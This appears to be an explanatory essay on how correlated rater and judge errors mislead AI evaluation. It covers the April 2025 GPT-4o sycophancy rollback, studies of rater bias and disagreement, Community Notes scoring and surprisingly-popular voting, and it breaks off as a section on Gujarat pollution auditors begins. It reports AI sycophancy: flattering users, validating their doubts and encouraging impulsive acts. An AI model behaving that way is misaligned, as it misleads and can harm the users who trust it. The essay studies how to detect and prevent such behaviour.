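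Their method, JABER, tracks the possibility that judges are biased and uses it to determine whether to inspect, relabel, call in an arbiter or stop. In a test with 40 factual claims, it made no mistakes, while a version that assumed the judges were independent made one. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because there were so few claims and some simpler methods also made no mistakes. Yang and colleagues also describe earlier approaches that model correlations between pairs of judges or separate an answer's quality from influences the judges share. Those approaches mainly combine verdicts already collected, whereas JABER also selects what to request next.

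JABER needs estimates of how reliable the judges are and how strongly each bias affects them. For the factual claims, Yang and colleagues estimated both from 16 other claims with known answers. A manager who doesn't suspect that judges prefer longer answers will leave that bias out of the model, and may still become certain of a wrong label.

Gold items can help with this because they show which mistakes judges share, even if nobody knows why. Suppose a company's first judge misses 10% of harmful outputs, and the company is choosing a second. Judge B also misses 10% overall, but misses 70% of the outputs that the first judge misses. Judge C misses 25% overall, but only 30% of those. If either judge can block an output, adding B lets through 7% of harmful outputs and adding C lets through only 3%, but a company that compared the candidates only on accuracy would choose B.

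## Many raters, one mistake: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which roughly means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

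OpenAI had many raters to draw on. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI used feedback from users to train the update, then tested it on a small number of them to help decide whether to release it.

### From thumbs-up to release

When OpenAI trains a model, several reward signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data.

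Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering reply used to score 0.2 points less than a plain one, and that each of three changes raised its score by 0.1. Tests of any single change would show nothing wrong, because the flattering reply would still score 0.1 less and training would discourage it. With all three changes, it would score 0.1 more than the plain reply, and training would encourage it.

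The combined model then did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. Users who were given the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, seemed to like it.

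Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell who approved the release or whether anyone objected.

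OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model on what people liked, then ran an A/B test to measure whether people liked the result. As with InstructGPT's guidelines, the same standard served for both training and evaluation.

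Suppose 54% of users prefer the new version when they see it beside the old one. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the company can't be sure which version users prefer. With a million, the margin is 0.1 points, and the company can be almost certain that they prefer the new one. Users probably did prefer the new version in April 2025. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as good evidence that the update was an improvement, and more ratings would only have made the company more confident.

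There were far fewer expert testers than users, but the testers talked to the model for a long time with OpenAI's rules in mind. They could report anything that bothered them, not just whether they liked a reply.

However, testers' vague unease is weak evidence that an update is bad, and it is easy to overrate in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only a 23% chance of being bad. That is too low to justify abandoning the update but high enough to justify another week of testing.

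OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B test looks good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, who will be most useful if OpenAI asks them something other than whether they like the model.

Raters can share many tendencies besides a liking for flattery. Many studies of these tendencies date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, but people have presumably changed less than the models have.

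### Instructions, length and a confident tone

Raters who follow the same faulty guideline can all make the same mistake, and even a sensible checklist shifts their scores in a common direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored AI answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same answers for a list of errors, such as repetition and irrelevance, before scoring them. The second group's scores were more closely related to almost every error on the list than the first group's were.

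The checklist changed which model came first. Falcon 40B beat MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 without the checklist, but lost by 3.66 to 3.77 with it. The first gap could easily be due to chance, but a company that used only one of these forms would never learn that the other might have produced a different winner.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

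| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' labels are right, the crowdworkers ranked the three tones in exactly the reverse order for errors. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most. Having several crowdworkers mark each answer gave little protection because they all read the same confident prose. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the result, since raters in an earlier part of the study correctly marked down answers to the wrong question more than 97% of the time.

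Raters also preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Later evidence is more mixed, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models scored verbose answers higher even though people didn't prefer them. Some of the padding in AI answers may therefore come from how companies train reward models, in which case better raters wouldn't remove it.

### A liking for agreement

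*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers they had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs more closely. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

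Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Majority voting magnifies a small bias that raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and each rater independently chooses that one 56% of the time. A majority of three raters will choose it 59% of the time, a majority of 101 about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. The reward model then learns from labels that make a slight preference look like a consistent one.

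In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader judge both how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They graded three collections of human comparisons, including the one that Sharma's pairs came from. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

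The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection Sharma had used, and 8.6 and 1.5 points in the other two. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strong when the user was right. So the newer evidence supports the conclusion that people reward flattery in many cases, but not that they generally do.

Asking users whether a chatbot is biased may not reveal sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

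### What raters don't know, and how long they have

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each one, a model wrote a correction and a persuasive defence of the mistake. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two without looking anything up.

The raters usually preferred the correction to the false answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. A fifth rater adds little protection if all five believe the same misconception. A preference model used in training Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, did no better, and preferred the false answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

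Lack of time has a similar effect, because raters in a hurry tend to skip the same slow checks. Hosking and colleagues asked their raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for checking a pair of answers. The median rater earned over £13 an hour, and so must have spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error. This may be one reason the raters missed so many false claims. But more time isn't always enough, as the untimed experiment that Casper and colleagues cite showed.

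One could also keep the same raters and trust them less on subjects they don't know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes training the reward model in a way that accounts for how well each rater's choices are likely to match what the rater really values. In the paper's test, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method needs a good estimate of what each rater knows, and it can't supply knowledge that no rater has.

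### Where the raters come from

The three collections in Meta's study came from different people. In the first, crowdworkers imagined that they had written the requests. The second came from Chatbot Arena, an open website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. For the third, Community Alignment, researchers recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

These groups differed most clearly when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. On Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other by 23.4 percentage points. Among the crowdworkers the margin was 3.4 points, and in the five-country collection it was −2.3, so those raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

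The whole difference cannot be attributed to recruitment, because the collections also had different questions and instructions. But of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like the people who pressed ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, since both judge replies to their own messages. The Arena voters' overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Collecting another million votes there would measure this preference more precisely but would not correct it.

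### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Raters can also make the same mistake because they secretly get their answers from the same AI system. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk one dollar each to summarise medical research. They then trained a detector, 99% accurate on test examples, to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They also recorded what the workers typed and pasted.

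They estimated that workers had used AI for between 33% and 46% of the summaries. Because there were only 46 summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. The keystrokes supported the detector, which flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

The estimate is a poor guide to how many raters use AI now, because it dates from June 2023 and comes from a summary-writing task, which is more tedious than choosing between two answers. Harvey and colleagues interviewed research teams in late 2025 and found that the worry had not gone away.

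Suppose five raters would each be right 80% of the time working alone, as in the earlier examples, and a chatbot is also right 80% of the time. The raters' majority vote would be right 94% of the time if they all worked alone. If three of them copy the chatbot, its answer always wins the vote, and the panel is right only 80% of the time. If each rater has a 40% chance of copying it, at least three will do so in about a third of panels. The damage is worse if the chatbot is the model in training, because it then helps to grade its own work.

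### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging may not cancel the errors of people who answer erratically, though managers expect it to. In the dataset it used, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for the same thing.

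The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Hiring more people like the less consistent, more lenient raters would therefore lower the average further.

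The researchers then simulated panels of five. When they removed the less consistent half of the raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. In an appendix, they report that 17 requests flipped when only the more consistent raters remained and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did. Some verdicts were evidently so close that they depended on which raters were on the panel.

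This doesn't show that the stricter raters were right. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices this will give more varied scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so screening applicants for those traits wouldn't prevent it.

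A company can measure how inconsistent its raters are by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that, at 50 cents a rating, 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. This check is cheap, but a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass it.

### Choosing a remedy for each cause

Hiring more raters is usually the wrong response to errors that raters share, though it is the most obvious response to bad ratings. The table compares it with changes that address the cause of those errors.

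| What raters share | Adds more of the same | Can remove or reduce the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or a form | More raters with the same instructions | A second group with separately written instructions or a different form |
| Trust in long or confident answers | More raters reading the same text | Putting answers into a similar length and tone, or checking each claim separately |
| A liking for agreement | More users rating replies to themselves | Changing the user's stated opinion and comparing the replies |
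| Gaps in knowledge | More people with the same education | Specialists, or access to reliable sources |
| Too little time | More people on the same fee per item | Payment by the hour, with fewer items |
| A background or culture | More people from the same website | Raters from other places and groups |
| An AI assistant | More people working unobserved | Supervised work, or software that blocks pasting |

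Some of these measures have drawbacks. Rewriting an answer in a neutral tone may introduce or remove a mistake, and there may be few specialists in a subject. Blocking pasting will only stop lazy cheating, because someone determined to use a chatbot can read the item aloud to a phone.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't reliably remove a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played those values down. They had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

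The test for agreement is unusually useful because it doesn't depend on whether anyone likes a reply. Sharma and colleagues published a version of it eighteen months before the GPT-4o update. They asked chatbots to comment on a text, such as an argument or a poem, and changed only what the user said about it. The user might claim to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. None of these claims affects how good the text is, so a change in the feedback is a sign of sycophancy.

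The tested chatbots, which included two OpenAI models, were consistently more positive about a text when the user liked it. If OpenAI had run the same comparison on GPT-4o before and after the April update, it would have had a good chance of seeing the change. The result would also have given the testers who felt something was off a number to show their colleagues.

### Waiting for the outcome

A company can also check its raters' judgments against what happens later. After the update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that pleases people at first and annoys them after a month. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's impression, and someone can remain happy with bad advice for years.

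It is better to measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. A chatbot company could check whether the code its model wrote still works a week later, or whether the model's forecasts came true. The MASAI mammogram trial used a similar measure when it counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

For example, suppose a company randomly gives some users the new version of a model and others the old one. Among people who ask for help with a software bug, 10% of those with the old version are still stuck on it a week later, compared with 12% of those with the new version. The company needs about 3,800 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. ChatGPT could probably find that many quickly. Having a huge number of users helps here because it reduces the random error in a measure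 that flattery can't easily improve.

Outcomes can also mislead. People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so the number who return is a poor measure of whether it helped them. The April update passed OpenAI's A/B tests, which already tracked usage patterns.

Useful outcome data also takes time to collect. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release started, before a one-week follow-up could have finished. The company would not see some of the worst harm, such as a user leaving a good job or stopping a medicine because the model praised the idea. Such cases may be too rare to show up in a small trial. A company would do better to catch them before release by having testers present the model with bad plans and check whether it objects.

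## Keeping raters' disagreement: the DICES dataset and Community Notes

OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI sided with the far larger number of users who liked it. Majority voting similarly keeps the most common label and discards the rest as noise. This is sensible if a dissenting rater clicked the wrong button. But the rater may instead have read an unclear question differently, hold different values or know something the others don't, and then the discarded label may be the most useful one.

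### A hundred raters for each conversation

Most rating projects collect three to five labels per item, which is too few to tell these cases apart. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected many more. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of their two collections, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In the larger collection, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

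Some of the conversations were mild. In one reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

Raters in the smaller collection answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers recorded that rater's rating of the conversation as unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

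A majority vote could have hidden nearly all of those objections. If a third of the raters had objected to each conversation, the majority would have labelled all 350 safe, and about 12,000 "unsafe" ratings would have been lost. The real objections were presumably less evenly spread. With a small panel, the labels would also have depended on which raters were picked. When a third of all raters think a conversation is unsafe, a random panel of three will label it unsafe about 26% of the time, and a panel of five about 21% of the time.

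Aroyo and colleagues recruited people from different ethnic and age groups to see whether opinions about safety differed between those groups. They found that members of some groups agreed with one another more than members of others, but the pattern depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by the share who chose the most popular answer. These measures can differ because people who call almost everything safe will often agree, even if they can't tell a safe conversation from an unsafe one. Neither measure shows which group was stricter.

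A majority label can hide a split between groups that matters a great deal. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to one group, and 80% of them call a conversation unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 32% call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". If 32% of every group called another conversation unsafe, it would get the same label and the same vote count. Telling the two conversations apart requires a dataset that records who gave each label.

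The researchers also had a safety expert label each of the 350 conversations and five others check the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts define the guidelines for raters, so they may have recognised violations that the crowd missed, or applied a stricter policy than most people would want. Disagreement would probably be less common for ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose a mixture of safe and unsafe conversations in which people had deliberately provoked the chatbot.

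### Ten reasons for disagreeing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of paired AI answers: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

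The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
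| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

An example of the first cause is the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer described the software in the first person, while the other imitated its command prompt. A rater could prefer either answer without being mistaken.

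Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than rater error. The percentages are rough, because they come from small samples and the categories leave room for judgment. When three of the researchers sorted another 50 pairs from each collection, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

### What a reward model learns from a split vote

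The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers should be small where raters are split and large where they agree.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't behave this way. Given a random split pair and a random agreed pair, a useful model should give the split pair the smaller gap well over half the time. The standard models did so only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training them on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not fix this. A model trained on all the labels must still predict from the text alone whether a new pair of answers will divide people.

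A more basic limitation of giving each answer a single score is that it can hide disagreement. The gap between two answers' scores should be zero if everyone finds them equally good, but also if half the raters love them and the other half hate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both the average score for each answer and how widely raters' scores would spread around it. They treat a difference of less than half a point between a rater's scores for two answers as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 points as a strong preference.

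Suppose two answers have the same average score, and a rater's scores for them vary independently. If the standard deviation of each score is 0.2, about 92% of raters will call them tied. If the standard deviation is 1.5, only 19% will, and 48% will strongly prefer one of them.

Models of this kind identified split pairs better, with success rates of 58% to 65% on the same test, and the best of them predicted raters' choices about as accurately as standard models did. A company that relied on them would still miss many divisive answers.

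AI judges have a similar fault. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company might sensibly have its model refuse whenever a substantial minority thinks an answer would be dangerous, and such a judge would mark the model down for following that policy.

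### The case for a majority label

There are still good reasons to settle disagreements by vote. A model needs a target to train on, and it can't learn much from data that records only that people disagree. Some dissent is also just error. In DICES, one mistaken "yes" was enough to make a rater's overall verdict on a conversation "unsafe". If a rater has a 1% chance of making that mistake on each of 16 questions, they will wrongly object to about 15% of harmless conversations. A majority vote removes almost all of these errors.

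Voting theory provides another argument. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a reward model when several people have labelled each pair of answers. The usual method pools all the labels, so an answer's rank depends on its total share of wins, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The alternative trains only on the majority's choice for each pair, so an answer's rank depends on how many rivals it beats, which is the Copeland rule.

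Xiao and colleagues consider four properties that one might want from the resulting ranking:

- if everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks higher
- if most people rank an answer first, it comes first
- if an answer beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, it comes first
- if the head-to-head results form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it

When every rater has ranked every answer, pooling guarantees only the first property, while settling each pair by majority guarantees all four.

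An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the difference. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Colour | Wins when labels are pooled | Rivals beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

Pooling puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. A company that wants to avoid answers that many users hate might reasonably prefer the pooled result.

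Xiao and colleagues also prove that ordinary training has the third and fourth properties if exactly one person labels each pair, which companies often do to save money. They suggest that this helps explain why the method works well in practice. I think this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" that the reward model matches is then one person, who may not share the group's preference. If a different random member of the group labels each pair of colours, blue beats both rivals only 36% of the time, while red does 40% of the time.

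Reducing each pair to the majority's label before training also discards the size of the majority. Suppose three raters prefer answer A and two prefer answer B. If the model trains on all five labels, it learns to score A about 0.4 points higher, which correctly predicts that 60% of people will choose A. If it trains only on the majority's label, it treats this pair the same as a unanimous one, and training pushes the scores as far apart as it can.

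If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a chatbot that always gives A ignores two people in five. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time instead. When preferences are more complicated, they propose dividing people into groups with consistent preferences and weighting each group by its size. Standard training doesn't generally achieve this. The idea is attractive for matters of taste but bad for matters of fact, because the chatbot would repeat a misconception 40% of the time if 40% of raters believed it.

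### Community Notes

Votes can also count for more when they come from people who don't usually agree. X, then called Twitter, began testing this idea in January 2021 with Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings are good enough.

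At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group of like-minded people could meet this threshold by themselves. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they built at Twitter. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

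The program estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, without any data on people's politics. It chooses all the numbers to make its predictions as accurate as possible. If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, the last term is positive and the model predicts a favourable rating. Approval explained by shared viewpoints doesn't count towards the note's quality. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its quality was at least 0.40.

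Suppose 35 people rate two notes. Thirty are on the left (viewpoint −1) and five are on the right (viewpoint +1). All are equally lenient, and the general level is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total supporters | 30 (86%) | 22 (63%) |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | +0.1 |
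| Note's quality | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for people on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for people on the right, which matches how they voted. For note B, it predicts 0.6 and 0.8, the shares of each side that found it helpful. The old 84% test would have passed note A and failed note B. Under the new rule, X shows B and not A, and another thousand left-wing supporters would not raise A's quality.

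Unlike this example, the real program penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for quality as for viewpoint. If only the 30 people on the left had rated note A, either quality or viewpoint could explain its success, and the program would attribute about five times as much of it to viewpoint as to quality. A note therefore needs support from people with different viewpoints to get a high quality score.

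### Evaluations and criticism

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans also found the new method's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points more helpful.

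The researchers had used that survey to choose among several methods, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's benefit. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although some of the notes in it had scored too low for X to show them. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share it. These effects are substantial, but Twitter's own staff measured them. Support also remained uneven, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

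Other companies have copied the idea. In the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta explains that no fixed number of ratings is enough in its version, because the result depends on how many people who usually disagree find a note helpful.

The main weakness is that agreement across viewpoints does not guarantee accuracy. If one side rejects an accurate note, the note stays hidden, and this is most likely on the subjects that divide people most. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argued in *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) that the system falls short on misleading claims about elections.

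A determined group can also use its disagreement as a veto. X accepts only volunteers who have used the site actively for at least six months, confirmed their phone number and kept to its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). This makes fake accounts harder to use but doesn't stop real people from acting together. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The writer of the post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost its status. It isn't certain that the campaign caused this, but the article reports at least twenty other such appeals by two channels.

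Waiting for both sides to agree takes time, and a misleading post may do most of its damage in the first few hours. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) found that notes appeared too slowly, and reported that X began testing a new way to combine ratings in November of that year.

The 2022 system also excluded some raters who dissented. After a first calculation, it dropped those whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with other filters, this removed about half of all raters. Some were surely careless, but the rule would also exclude someone who often noticed errors that everyone else missed.

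A company could rate AI answers with the Community Notes formula, which would help mark down answers that please only one political camp. But the formula discounts only the preferences that divide raters. If people of all viewpoints enjoy flattery, it would count flattery as quality and would not have stopped the GPT-4o update.

### When the minority knows better

X has since added a safeguard against notes that are popular but wrong. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to X's public documentation, describes a rule that holds a note to a higher standard if many people rate it "incorrect" when the model would not predict that rating from them.

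The documentation calls such ratings "surprisingly popular", a phrase best known from a voting rule that Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017. Under their rule, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give the same one. The rule then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another one.

For example, *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that most people wrongly believe Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. Suppose 70% of a group say "west" and 30% say "east". Those who say "west" expect only 15% of people to say "east". Those who say "east" know that the mistake is common and expect 25% to say "east". The average prediction for "east" is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 25% = 18%. The actual figure is 30%, so "east" is surprisingly popular and the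 method selects it.

The rule works because people are unsure which answer is true. Suppose they know that roughly 30% would say "east" if it were true and 10% if it were false. Since nobody is certain, their predictions fall between 10% and 30%. The actual share is therefore above the average prediction if "east" is true and below it if "east" is false.

This reasoning works only if there is a true answer and an answer attracts more votes when it is true than when it is false. People must also answer honestly and share a roughly correct idea of how others would vote in each case. There must be enough people for the vote shares to be reliable, and a panel of three is too small.

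The rule could help with AI answers that cite invented sources. A rater who looks up the sources and finds they don't exist may realise that most colleagues won't check. But believers in a conspiracy theory also tend to think they know something other people don't. If 10% of raters hold such a belief and the group expects only 5% to, the rule will select the false answer. A dishonest rater can get a similar result by giving a wrong answer and predicting that almost nobody will agree.

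The rule can't settle differences in values. People who find a joke offensive may know they are in the minority, while everyone else underestimates how many of them there are. Their opinion is then surprisingly popular, but this doesn't make it correct.

### Working out what a disagreement means

One MultiPref request is for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other lists methods. Suppose six of ten raters prefer the refusal. Before choosing a label, a manager can find out what the other four object to.

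The cheapest first step is to show the same raters the same pair again a few weeks later. If many of them change their answers, much of the disagreement is probably noise, and a majority vote or a few more raters will resolve it. If they all repeat their original answers, carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

The manager can then ask for reasons, preferably before the raters see one another's. Some may have taken "physically discipline" to mean hitting an animal, and others to mean holding a dog back by its collar. In that case the request is ambiguous, and the best answer may be one that neither side saw, such as a question about what the user means. Reasons also show whether someone noticed a mistake that the others missed.

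When raters' reasons include factual claims, someone should check them, for example by asking a vet or consulting the research literature about whether a method injures animals. One rater with good evidence should outweigh nine without it.

If people still disagree once they understand the question and the facts, the manager should check whether they split by group. Suppose 104 people rate the answer that lists methods, and 12 of the 20 from one group call it unsafe, compared with 22 of the other 84. Chance alone would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. But a manager who tests 350 answers this way, and accepts any gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, should expect about 17 false alarms. It is safer to look for the same split across many similar answers, or to repeat the test with new raters.

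Large panels are expensive. DICES needed 36,400 usable ratings for 350 conversations, or about 1,200 hours of work at the median of two minutes per rating. The same number of ratings would cover 7,280 conversations with five raters each. A company could use large panels for a small sample of sensitive subjects and ordinary panels for everything else.

When raters split along group lines, no formula can determine whose view should prevail. A company might let the majority decide, give extra weight to the people an answer could hurt, or train the model to explain both views. Whoever makes this choice, or decides which groups to look for, is also an overseer. DICES can show whether Americans disagree by ethnicity, gender or age, but it has no categories for religion or politics, so a split along those lines would look like ordinary disagreement.

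## Auditors paid by the audited: the Gujarat pollution experiment

A company might want an outsider to check the work of whoever settles its raters' disagreements. The check is of little use if the outsider has a reason to report that all is well. Auditors often do, because in most industries the organisation they inspect chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of a few hundred factories, then measured the effects on the audits and on pollution.

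### What a cheap audit bought

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by ordering the most polluting kinds of factory to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

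The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years running, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. These rules had little effect, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and reportedly as little as 10,000 for some. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors probably never took the readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

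### The trial

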